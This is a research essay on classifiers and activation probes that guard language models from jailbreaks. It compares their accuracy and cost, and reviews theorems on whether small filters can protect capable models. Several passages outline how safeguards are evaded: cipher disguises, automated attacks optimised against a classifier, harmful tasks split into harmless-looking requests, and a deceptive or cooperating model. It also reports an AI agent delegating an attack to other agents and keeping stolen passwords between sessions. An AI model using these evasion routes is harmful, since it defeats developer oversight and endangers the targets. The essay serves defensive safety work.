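| Classifier | Familiar attacks caught | Unfamiliar attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged in the unfamiliar test | Cost per million prompts |
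|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 95.5% | 27.0% | 7% | $0.17 |
| LightGBM | 95.9% | 26.0% | 3% | $2.77 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 95.5% | 47.9% | about 19% | $7.68 |
| Gemma 2 | 97.1% | 66.5% | about 22% | $13.54 |

On familiar attacks, the SVM came within two percentage points of Gemma at an eightieth of the cost. It also did far better than the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard, which was not trained on these collections. WildGuard caught 80% of the attacks and wrongly flagged about 53% of the harmless prompts. It did worse partly because its makers trained it to detect a different range of content.

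However, the familiar test was easy. Flagging every prompt would have given an F1 score of 70, while a simple classifier that used only ten words or phrases scored 78, and one that used 100 scored 90. Prompts from the same collection often share wording, so a classifier can score well by matching vocabulary alone.

Recognising vocabulary helps little when the wording is new. The SVM and LightGBM missed nearly three-quarters of the unfamiliar attacks, while Gemma missed a third. But Gemma also flagged about seven times as many harmless prompts as LightGBM. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier comparison of guard models, LightGBM would catch about 34% of the attacks at a 5% false-positive rate, and Gemma about 33%. These estimates are very rough because the unfamiliar test had only 100 harmless prompts, but they suggest that Gemma's apparent advantage may come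 mostly from its threshold and that neither model handled new attacks well.

Majhi and colleagues also report that Mamba, a neural network with 130 million parameters, caught 97.5% of the unfamiliar attacks. However, its training data may have included the collections those attacks came from, and it wrongly flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts.

A third test used the familiar prompts with some of their characters altered. LightGBM, the smaller classifier, caught 94% of these attacks, and Gemma caught 56%. But a version of LightGBM described in an appendix caught only about 21%, apparently because it had trained on unaltered prompts. Training on altered text therefore seems to matter much more here than the type of classifier.

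Putting a small classifier first in a cascade doesn't solve the problem of new attacks. Majhi and colleagues passed a prompt from LightGBM to Mamba only when LightGBM's prediction was uncertain. On the unfamiliar test, LightGBM and a simple keyword filter missed 2,307 of the 3,196 attacks. Passing the uncertain fifth of the prompts to Mamba caught 397 of these, leaving 60% of all the attacks undetected. LightGBM had classified many of the rest as harmless with high confidence, because the words that would have worried a person weren't associated with attacks in its training data.

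*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach to escalation, training a separate model, called a router, to recognise prompts that a small guard model is likely to get wrong and send them to a larger one. The router also depends on its training data. When Majhi and colleagues trained their own router on unaltered prompts, it escalated only 0.4% of the altered ones and did worse than the fixed rule.

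### Retraining after a new attack

Once a developer has examples of a new attack, even a very small classifier can learn to catch many of its variants. The two main tests by Majhi and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the benefit. In the unfamiliar test, LightGBM caught 26% of attacks from five collections after training on no examples from them. The same collections should supply about 480 of the 3,168 attacks in the familiar test, where LightGBM had trained on other examples from them and missed only 131 attacks in total. Even if every miss came from those five collections, LightGBM caught over 70% of their attacks.

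A company can respond quickly to a bypass, as Anthropic did when Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards were bypassed. It had trained a new classifier against the bypass by the time the US government lifted its export controls, 18 days after imposing them. However, some of the added protection came from mistakenly flagging more routine coding work.

Retraining can make a classifier worse at tasks it has already learned. Majhi and colleagues first trained Mamba to detect hate speech, toxic language and personal data, then trained it on jailbreaks. The second round raised its F1 score on familiar jailbreaks from 3 to 96 but lowered its score on toxic language from 63 to 30. Mixing old examples into the new training data might prevent this. Sharma and colleagues recommend testing whether a new version has become weaker against any particular kind of attack, even if it looks better overall.

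The developer also has to discover the attack before retraining can help, and that may take a long time if the classifier gives the successful attempts low scores.

### What data can't yet replace

For a known attack, a developer who generates training examples automatically could probably supply the extra ones a small classifier needs. In Canale's reanalysis of spam classifiers, the number of examples needed to reach a fixed level of robustness fell roughly as N^−0.42, where N is the number of parameters. On that trend, a classifier a tenth as large would need about 2.6 times as many examples, and one a hundredth as large about 7 times as many.

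That exchange rate applies only when the attack stays the same, since the small classifiers that Howe and colleagues trained did much worse than the large ones against a slightly altered attack. Varied training data can reduce the number of attacks that are new to a classifier, but only if the developer anticipates the right variations.

It is harder to tell whether better training data can make up for a small model's lack of specialist knowledge. Sharma and colleagues attribute their classifiers' 26% false-positive rate on GPQA chemistry questions to the small model's limited understanding. But the harmless chemistry in their constitution is mostly everyday or school-level, such as cooking, cleaning products and classroom experiments. GPQA's questions are much more advanced, so missing training examples may explain some of the false positives. In preliminary experiments, the researchers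 reduced false positives by adding harmless categories that an earlier version had blocked too often. Adding specialist chemistry in the same way, for classifiers of several sizes, would show how much of the 26% is due to size.

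## Can the guarded model's own computation do the guarding?

An activation probe can check every exchange with almost no extra computation. In Anthropic's tests, a probe caught about as many attacks as a separate classifier between 2% and 9% of the guarded model's size. Retraining a single layer of the guarded model worked better than the probe but required more computation. The main doubts are about how well probes handle very long prompts, harmless science questions and attackers who adapt to them.

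### From activations to a score

For each token t, a probe that reads every layer joins the layers' activations into one long list, a_t. It then calculates

z_t = w · a_t + b

p_t = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z_t))

Here w is the list of learned weights, w · a_t is the weighted sum of the activations, and b is a learned constant. The raw score z_t can be any number, and the second line turns it into a probability of harm between 0 and 1.

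Suppose a toy model has only three activations per token, and for one token they are 0.8, −0.2 and 1.5. If the weights are 2, 1 and 1 and b is −2, the raw score is 1.6 − 0.2 + 1.5 − 2 = 0.9, which gives a probability of 71%. Training changes only w and b, so the guarded model's answers stay the same.

A probe this simple contains no knowledge of chemistry. It can only detect what the guarded model has already computed, such as that an oddly worded question is about a nerve agent.

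A probe on a model with L layers of width d needs 2Ld operations per token, at two operations per weight. Cunningham and colleagues calculated 377,000 operations for Gemma 3 27B by assuming 46 layers and a width of 4,096. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) lists 62 layers and a width of 5,376 for the same model, which gives about 667,000. With those dimensions, the probe needs about 1/12,000 as many operations as a 4-billion-parameter classifier, instead of 1/20,000. Either figure is negligible next to the 54 billion operations that the guarded model itself performs for each token, so the correction makes no practical difference.

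### What size of classifier does a probe match?

Anthropic's *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared separate classifiers with several ways of reusing the guarded model's own computation. The guarded model was the largest of a family of Claude 3 Sonnet models. The separate classifiers were trained from smaller models in the family and needed about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much computation as the largest.

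The training data was about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. For the test, the researchers used about 4,000 dangerous biology questions in various disguises and 2,500 prompts from Anthropic's earlier red-teaming. The harmless test prompts included many that looked harmful, so false alarms were more common than they would be in ordinary traffic.

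The researchers compared the classifiers by the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate. They included only false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and put them on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. The ordinary area under the curve would mostly reflect false-positive rates too high for any real service.

| Method | Extra computation, as a share of the guarded model's | Performance |
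|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% (illustrative) | below the 0.6% classifier |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% (illustrative) | between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Last layer retrained | 4.25% (illustrative) | about equal to the 25% classifier |

Anthropic keeps its models' designs secret, so three of the compute figures are illustrative rather than measured. This doesn't affect the size equivalents in the last column, which are based on how well each method performed.

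The weakest probe averages the activations over the whole prompt, so a short harmful passage in a long text barely changes its score. If 100 harmful tokens have a raw score of 3 and 9,900 harmless ones have a raw score of −2, the average is −1.95, almost the same as the −2 of an entirely harmless prompt. The moving-average probe uses the same weights but scores every token separately. It keeps a running average that gives half its weight to the newest token, and the highest value of that average is the final score. The third probe adds a question at the end of the prompt about whether the text contains harmful biology, and uses the activations at the last token. It performs no better than the moving-average probe and takes more compute, because the guarded model has to process the question.

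The separate classifiers might have done better with more training. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained each small model on an amount of data proportional to its size, and say that much more data, or distillation from a larger model, could favour small classifiers.

The high-stakes study gives a second estimate from a different task. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as those seeking medical advice. The guarded model was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, and the probes read one layer near the middle. On average across six test collections, the best probes did better than a fine-tuned Llama with 1 billion parameters and somewhat worse than one with 8 billion. Their performance therefore matched that of a fine-tuned model between 1.4% and 11% of the guarded model's size, which is similar to Anthropic's estimate.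 A classifier that only counted words did far worse, so the probes were detecting more than alarming vocabulary.

These probes would still make poor classifiers on their own. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, while the best language model caught 55%. The definition of "high-stakes" is vague, and another language model, GPT-4o, assigned the labels, so some of the errors may be disagreements over the definition.

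### Retraining only the last layer

The best method that reuses the guarded model's computation adds a retrained copy of the model's last layer. The model processes the prompt as usual until it reaches the last layer. The original layer then writes the answer, while the retrained copy completes a sentence saying whether the prompt was harmful. The original layer doesn't change, so training the classifier can't make the chatbot worse.

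This classifier performed about as well as a separate one a quarter of the guarded model's size. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues say in one summary that it did slightly better, but elsewhere they describe the two as similar, so it is safest to treat them as equal. If the illustrative compute figure is roughly right, the retrained layer achieves this with about a sixth of the computation.

Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement over retraining only the last one. This suggests that most of the information the classifier needs is already in the activations when they reach the last layer.

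On prompts like those in the training data, the retrained layer performed like a much smaller model, but it outperformed such models on the disguised test prompts. The researchers attribute this advantage to the large model underneath. If they are right, reusing a large model's computation helps most with new disguises, where separate small classifiers do worst.

Unlike a probe, the retrained layer can delay the answer slightly, because the guarded model has to process the added question first. It also uses perhaps forty times as much compute as a probe, though still far less than a separate classifier of equal strength.

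### Teaching a probe to judge unfinished answers

The 2025 probes read only requests. A probe that also scores unfinished answers has to learn from exchanges that each have a single label. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph on pesticides, and only one goes on to explain how to make a weapon. Ordinary training would treat the shared paragraph as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, so the probe would learn to score it at about 50%.

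Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways in 2026. First, they averaged the raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens:

m_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) ÷ 16

If one token has a raw score of 8 and the 15 before it have scores of −2, that token alone would give a probability of harm of over 99.9%. The average of all 16 scores is −1.4, which gives about 20%. Averaging therefore prevents one high-scoring token from stopping a harmless answer, but a run of suspicious tokens still stops the answer. Averaging over about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer windows let more attacks through.

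Second, they gave the most suspicious parts of each exchange the most weight in training. If y is the label of the whole exchange and L is the penalty for a wrong prediction, training minimises

loss = Σ_t u_t × L(y, p_t), where u_t = e^(m_t) ÷ Σ_s e^(m_s)

and p_t is now the probability calculated from the average m_t. Suppose an exchange has three positions with averages of −3, 0 and 3. Their weights are 0.2%, 5% and 95%. In a harmful exchange, the probe can give the innocent opening a low score at almost no penalty, as long as it gives a high score once the harm appears. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets nearly all the weight, so the probe learns to avoid it. This suits streaming because a single flag is enough to stop an answer.

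In service, the probe uses a moving average instead of the 16-token window, because this needs only one stored number per conversation.

The researchers tested the resulting probe on Claude Sonnet 4, using about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges from people whose attempts were not in the training data. When every classifier was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the probe let through fewer attacks than the smaller of the two external classifiers from the two-model cascade, and almost as few as the one built from Haiku 4.5. Each training change helped on its own, and using both helped most.

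About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe that read every layer, and probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse. The true figure may be somewhat higher than 1.4%, because the test counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even after harmful text had appeared.

The probes in the 2025 study read a single layer and used simpler training, so the estimate of 2% to 9% may be too low for newer probes. Updating the estimate would require the sizes of Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, which Anthropic hasn't published.

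### Why a probe and a classifier work well together

Cunningham and colleagues also combined pairs of classifiers by averaging their raw scores. Haiku 4.5 with the probe let through substantially fewer attacks than either did alone. Pairing Haiku 4.5 with the smaller external classifier brought only a modest improvement, even though that classifier adds about a third to Haiku's computation and the probe adds almost none.

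Averaging helps when two classifiers make different mistakes. If their errors have the same typical size s and a correlation of r, the typical error of the average is

s × √((1 + r) ÷ 2)

Averaging reduces the typical error by only 2.5% when the correlation is 0.9, but by 13% when it is 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues compared how the classifiers ranked the jailbreak attempts and found that the probe agreed with Haiku 4.5 less than the smaller external classifier did. The probe had learned from the same exchanges, so the difference probably comes from its reading activations instead of text.

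Lower correlation may not explain the whole gain. The probe alone also performed better than the smaller external classifier alone, so it would have added more to a pair even if its mistakes had been just as similar. The researchers also chose the best weighting for each pair on the same exchanges they used for testing, which inflates every pair's results. This matters little for the probe and Haiku, since equal weights did almost as well.

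The high-stakes study had similar findings. Adding scores from a fine-tuned model with 1 billion parameters improved the probe's results, even though that model did worse than the probe on its own. But adding scores from a model of the same size that was given only written instructions instead of fine-tuning made the results much worse, so the added model has to be reasonably good.

In Anthropic's production system, the probe chooses which exchanges to escalate, and its raw score also counts for 55% of the final decision on those exchanges. The external classifier's score counts for the other 45%.

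### Google's probes and the problem of long prompts

Google has used probes in its public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which aimed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The hardest problem was prompt length, because Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, and a harmful request may be only a few lines in a huge collection of code.

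A probe that averages its scores over a long prompt with only a few harmful lines misses them. Using the highest token score instead causes more false alarms as prompts get longer. If each token independently had a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a false alarm, a 1,000-token prompt would cause one 0.01% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt about 9% of the time.

The design that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise between the two. It works in four steps:

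1. It takes each token's activations from a layer halfway through the model.
2. A small neural network, with two layers of 100 units, transforms them.
3. Ten sets of learned weights, called attention heads, give each token a score and decide how much that score should count.
4. The probe averages the scores within every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average in the prompt.

The researchers also used AlphaEvolve to try about 2,500 probe designs. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best.

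The table compares these probes with simpler ones and with three Gemini models that were given written instructions but not trained for the task. The rewritten attacks are attacks that a language model disguised. The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
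|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 2.53% |
| Selected probe | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Simple probe, average of all tokens | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
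| Simple probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% | 8.63% |

As expected, one of the two simple probes missed nearly every long attack, and the other flagged more than one in eight long harmless prompts. The moving-average probe had done well in Anthropic's 2025 study, which suggests that a probe's results on prompts of ordinary length are weak evidence of how it will do on very long ones. Anthropic's 2026 comparison of probes and classifiers cut off every exchange at 20,000 tokens, so it doesn't show how the newer probe would perform on exchanges of a million tokens.

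Developers can instead train a probe on long prompts. An ordinary attention probe trained this way had a weighted error of 2.38%, slightly lower than that of the new designs, but training it cost 22 times as much.

In Kramár and colleagues' main results, Flash and Pro have lower weighted errors than every probe, so these results don't support their claim that one version of their probe outperformed all the language models. When missed attacks were weighted less, at a fiftieth of a false alarm on ordinary traffic, the selected probe's error was 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The margins of error are wide, so the safest conclusion is that the best probes came close to Flash, the model they were guarding, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the selected probe passed its uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Flash, the pair had a lower error than either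 alone.

The comparison favors the probes because they were trained for the task and the Gemini models were not. Sharma and colleagues found that a trained Haiku outperformed a larger Sonnet that was only given instructions, so a trained Flash-Lite might well beat the probes.

### Does a probe improve as the guarded model does?

A separate classifier does not become more capable after training, but a probe takes its inputs from the guarded model, so a more capable model should give it better information. If a probe always matched a classifier 2% of the guarded model's size, it would match a 2-billion-parameter classifier on a 100-billion-parameter model and a 20-billion-parameter classifier on a trillion-parameter model. Protection would then improve as the guarded model grew, with almost no extra computation.

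The only direct test in these studies modestly supports the idea that probes work better on larger models. McKenzie and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on three models and measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one. AUROC was 0.887 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 0.913 for Gemma 3 with 27 billion and 0.916 for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. Size may not explain the improvement, because most of it was between the two smaller models, which belong to different families.

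Increasing model size helped more when the researchers asked the model whether a conversation was high-stakes than when they used a probe. In one set of the paper's figures, the score rises from 0.877 for the 8-billion-parameter model to 0.929 for the 70-billion-parameter model, and in the other it rises from 0.916 to 0.970. Both gains are over 0.05, compared with 0.029 for the probe. The larger model could evidently make distinctions that a probe on one of its layers didn't detect. Probes that use every layer might detect some of them, but nobody has published that comparison across several model sizes.

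So probes probably improve as models do, but more slowly. Even this slower improvement gives them an advantage over a separate classifier that its developer doesn't update.

### New models, science questions and attackers

A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so Anthropic needed a new one when it moved from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. An external classifier reads only text, so it can keep working when the guarded model changes. Training a new probe is quick: McKenzie and colleagues needed at most two hours on a single graphics processor once they had stored the activations, and Google trained its probes on only 3,175 prompts. Testing takes much longer, and it may have to be repeated for each new model because red-teaming results for one model's probe may not hold for the next. Red-teamers spent 1,736 hours attacking Anthropic's probe cascade.

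Probes may also inconvenience scientists. Cunningham and colleagues report that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, though they don't say by how much. A weighted sum may be too simple to tell those requests from dangerous ones. The problem is less serious in a cascade, and it may depend on the subject. In Google's tests, the selected probe flagged 6.7% of harmless questions about computer security, the same share as Gemini Pro and less than half the share Flash flagged.

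It is unclear whether probes are harder or easier to attack than external classifiers. Anthropic argues that they are harder to fool, because changing a model's activations is more difficult than changing what it writes. One plausible reason is that a disguised request is useful to an attacker only if the guarded model can work out its meaning, which must then be somewhere in the activations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes may instead be easier to attack, partly because a probe is built into the model under attack. A prompt that changes how the model processes a request also changes the activations that the probe uses.

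Few tests show how well probes withstand attacks designed to get past them. The 2025 study used attacks aimed at other classifiers. McKenzie and colleagues tried about 100 difficult prompts written by hand, and found both false alarms caused by single words such as "emergency" and risky requests that scored too low. Kramár and colleagues used an automated attacker that received feedback on whether each attempt had got past the probe. They concluded that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The selected probe missed 42% of the rewritten attacks, twice as many as Flash did.

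The best evidence for probes is the red-teaming of Anthropic's probe cascade, although it tested the whole system rather than the probe alone. Red-teamers found only one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries, and they should have found more if it were easy to keep the probe's score low while getting useful answers. But this probe only had to pick out the most suspicious 5.5% of traffic, which is much easier than deciding alone which 0.05% to refuse.

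McKenzie and colleagues also note that targeted attacks can defeat probes, though such attacks often require access to the guarded model's weights. Outsiders don't have the weights of Claude or Gemini. Anyone can download those of an open model such as Llama, but someone running their own copy could simply switch the probe off.

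## Is there a point at which a classifier is too small?

Nobody has shown that a classifier must fail once it is below some fraction of the guarded model's size. There is, however, an argument that a classifier much weaker than its model will always fail. It has three premises:

1. The guarded model understands some requests that a much weaker classifier can't.
2. An attacker can find such a request and still get a useful answer.
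3. The classifier lets through what it doesn't understand.

Capable models can understand disguised requests that weaker models can't. Whether attackers can exploit this depends on how much the disguise worsens the model's answers, and that loss is shrinking. But a developer can train a classifier to block text it can't read, so a small classifier won't necessarily fail against disguised requests.

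### Does the guarded model understand more?

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested how well Claude models answer biology questions under 28 known jailbreaks, 19 of which use a cipher. They tested three of the models on GPQA Diamond. Claude Opus 4.5 decoded four ciphers that Claude Haiku 4.5 could not. Models that decoded a cipher tended to answer the question correctly, with a correlation of 0.79.

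This is close to a real pairing of model and classifier, because Anthropic built the external classifier in its probe cascade from Haiku 4.5. However, the experiment tested Haiku as a chatbot, which had to decode each question and then answer it. A classifier trained on disguised requests may recognise that a request is in cipher without being able to decode it.

### The argument as a theorem

The strongest formal version comes from Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their main theorem is about input filters, which correspond to input classifiers, and it sets three conditions:

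- The filter's developers can send prompts to the guarded model while training the filter, but the filter doesn't have full access to the model's weights when in use.
- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- The filter accepts nearly all prompts from a varied source of harmless ones, so it can't succeed by rejecting everything.

For any such source of harmless prompts, there are a language model and a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can tell apart from the harmless ones.

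The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Solving one takes about t steps, each of which depends on the one before, while the work of making it grows only with the logarithm of t. If t is a billion, its logarithm in base 2 is about 30. Cryptographers have had a candidate since 1996 and believe it is secure, though nobody has proved it. In the theorem, a harmful request is hidden in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't.

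The theorem therefore limits how many steps a filter can take in sequence, not how many parameters it has. Suppose a 50-layer classifier gives its verdict after a single pass, while the 80-layer model it guards reasons for 10,000 tokens before answering. If each layer counts as one step, the classifier takes 50 steps in sequence and the model takes up to 800,000. Increasing the classifier's parameter count to match the model's would barely change this gap, but letting a small classifier reason before its verdict would narrow it considerably.

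The theorem doesn't give a minimum size either. The definition of a time-lock puzzle guarantees only that nobody can solve it within t^ε sequential steps, for some unspecified ε below 1. When t is a million, that limit is 1,000 steps if ε is 0.5 and about 250,000 if ε is 0.9.

### What the theorem doesn't prove

The theorem shows only that there is some model a weak filter can't protect. The model in the proof is designed to find concealed instructions and follow them. Ball and colleagues accept that this behaviour is contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography that looked artificial have often led to real attacks. Their example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that seemed purely theoretical until someone used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. This is a good reason not to claim that an input classifier is secure, but it isn't evidence that any current chatbot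 has the weakness.

The theorem also doesn't cover systems that check answers. In the proof, the model responds to the concealed request as it would to a plain one, so an output classifier would receive an ordinary harmful answer. The theorem doesn't cover activation probes either, because they use the model's internal computation.

Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output filters, which applies even to filters that run longer than the model. It assumes a kind of harm that neither the model nor the filter can check directly, such as the distant effects of a complicated business plan. They point out that output filters are trivial to build if harm is easy to judge. An expert can usually tell whether a text gives instructions for making a chemical weapon, so the theorem is less relevant to weapons classifiers than to classifiers for harms that even experts would miss.

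Two further theorems show that no efficient input filter can protect a model that cooperates with the attacker, for instance by sharing a secret key, even if the filter is more powerful than the model. A commercial model would behave this way only if someone tampered with it or it learned to deceive its developer.

### Can any classifier judge every answer?

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, had already argued that no filter can reliably judge text by its meaning. One of their arguments uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour falls into a forbidden class. Chatbots write programs, so no classifier can judge all their answers correctly. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. Antivirus software faces the same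 theoretical limit and is still useful.

Their other argument applies to texts of limited length. Suppose a user and a model can use any reversible code, and the filter isn't given the one they chose. A bread recipe could then stand for a forbidden text. The filter must therefore either block every answer, since any of them might carry a forbidden meaning for some reader, or allow everything.

This proof relies on a very strict standard, which forbids any text that could have a hidden meaning. A real classifier estimates how likely a text is to be harmful, and almost no bread recipes hide anything harmful. The proof also assumes that the model can apply any secret code without mistakes, which current models can't always do, although access to programming tools helps. Finally, it covers filters that read only the answer, whereas an exchange classifier also reads the prompt.

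Only one of these results depends on the filter being weaker than the model.

| Result | Filters covered | Main assumptions | Depends on a weaker filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and colleagues, main theorem | input filters much faster than the model | time-lock puzzles exist | yes |
| Ball and colleagues, cooperating model | all efficient input filters | standard encryption is secure | no |
| Ball and colleagues, output theorem | all efficient output filters | time-lock puzzles exist, and the harm is hard to judge | no |
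| Glukhov and colleagues | all output filters that judge meaning | the model can apply any reversible code | no |

### Recognising harm may take less ability than causing it

A person can recognise instructions for making explosives without being able to write correct ones. Similarly, a misuse classifier only has to detect an attempt to describe a synthesis, whether or not the synthesis would work. OpenAI's topic classifier has an even easier task, because it only has to recognise biology. This helps explain why classifiers built from small models have performed fairly well in red-teaming.

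The advantage is smaller near the boundary between allowed and forbidden content, as the Haiku-based classifiers' false alarms on advanced chemistry questions suggest. It disappears if the classifier can't read the text at all.

### Blocking what the classifier can't read

A classifier can treat unreadable text as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues say they train their input classifiers to block text that looks like a cipher. They also found that when an attacker scatters a harmful request through a longer text, the model's answer often reassembles the request in a form that resembles a cipher. An exchange classifier can then catch a request that the input classifier missed.

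Blocking text that a small model may not be able to read would cause more false positives, because harmless traffic also contains such text, including encoded files, program logs and rare languages. If 0.5% of harmless exchanges contained it, blocking them all would raise the probe cascade's refusal rate from 0.05% to 0.55%, an elevenfold increase.

Escalating these exchanges would be much less disruptive than blocking them. The developer could send them to a copy of the guarded model trained as a classifier, which should be able to read most of what the guarded model can. If they make up 0.5% of traffic, this would add only about 0.5% to total computation. A small first stage would then need to detect when it can't read something, which is easier than reading it.

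This doesn't work for disguises that look like ordinary writing. If a request uses everyday words as a prearranged code, a small classifier may misclassify it with high confidence. The copy of the guarded model could also be vulnerable to the same jailbreak as the original.

### What a disguise costs the attacker

Disguising a request can make the answer worse, because the model has to decode the request, and sometimes encode its answer, while working on the problem. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax*. They trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, then used jailbreaks to get answers and graded them. Accuracy fell by up to 92%.

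Cunningham and colleagues found large losses of accuracy in a more capable model. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly without a disguise, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the model kept about half of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and about a seventh under the second.

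Jailbreaks lower the scores of newer models less. Zhu and colleagues tested five Claude models on five sets of biology questions. To avoid underestimating what an attacker could achieve, they worded each question in ten ways and kept the best-scoring wording for each jailbreak and question set. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6, set to think for as long as possible, lost 7.7%. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 scored higher on all five sets than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

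A classifier can become less adequate without changing if its developer puts it in front of a more capable model, because the new model can decode more kinds of disguised requests and gives better answers to them.

The loss is still larger for tasks that require reasoning. Averaged over all models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a set that mostly tests recall. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40%.

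Even a small loss matters if a project has many steps. Suppose a model normally gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, so it gets all ten right 35% of the time. A loss of 7.7% per step lowers that to 16%, and a loss of a third per step lowers it to 0.6%. These figures assume that the attacker can't spot a wrong answer and ask again. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to count on this loss when arguing that a model is safe.

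The study is limited to one company's models and uses harmless questions to stand in for dangerous ones. Most of the jailbreaks fail against Anthropic's current classifiers, so the average loss doesn't measure the loss from attacks that work.

### The strongest attack doesn't rely on a disguise

Zhu and colleagues also measured how often each jailbreak got past Anthropic's current classifier, using 25 harmful biology prompts on each of three guarded models.

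| Jailbreak | Prompts that got past the classifier | Loss of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attack optimised against the classifier | 92–100% | under 5% |
| Best of the other attacks | 84% on two of the three models | 10–14% |
| Some complex ciphers | 52–92% | about a third |
| Most others | close to 0% | varied |

The complex ciphers fit the capability-gap argument best, since the guarded model can read them and the classifier often misses them. But an attacker who uses them also loses much of the model's ability. Most of the other disguises failed, which suggests that the classifier often blocks text it may not be able to decode.

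The automated attack was the most effective, and it doesn't seem to depend on the gap between the classifier and the model it guards. Zhu and colleagues think the attack influences the classifier's verdict while leaving the question unchanged. If so, the classifier fails on a request it can read. A larger classifier might resist the attack better, but the study tested only one classifier, so it can't show whether size would help.

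With only 25 prompts per model, these percentages are imprecise. A result of 23 out of 25 has a 95% interval of about 74% to 99%. Even 74% would be a serious failure for a classifier working alone, though such an attack involves many blocked attempts, which could alert the developer.

### When the classifier lacks context

A classifier of any size can miss harm that is spread over several requests. Code that encrypts files is part of both ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, and ordinary backup software. Glukhov and colleagues use ransomware to show how someone could assemble a harmful program from individually harmless parts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives a real example, in which people used a chatbot to get remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as many honest applicants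 do.

A larger classifier wouldn't solve this problem. If one in a million people who ask for file-encryption code is writing ransomware, the correct score based on the request alone is one in a million. A more capable model might estimate this more accurately, but the probability would still be too low to justify blocking the request.

Seeing several requests together can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose that one user in a million is an attacker, and that each of six requests is ten times as common among attackers as among other users. If the requests are otherwise independent, each one multiplies the odds by ten:

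odds after n requests = 10^(−6) × 10^n

After one request, the odds are 1 to 100,000. After five they are 1 to 10, and after six they are even. A simple monitor that sees all six requests can therefore do better than a very capable classifier that sees only one.

But a monitor that waits for the whole pattern may act too late. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), an AI agent working through a divided task typically does some harm, such as gaining access to passwords, several requests before the last one. To prevent that harm, the monitor has to act on early signs.

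### Anthropic's monitoring across requests

Recent attacks give Anthropic reasons to look beyond single exchanges. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, criminals stole a company's API key, which lets software use Claude through that company's account, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), an AI agent delegated parts of an attack on roughly 50 organisations to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next.

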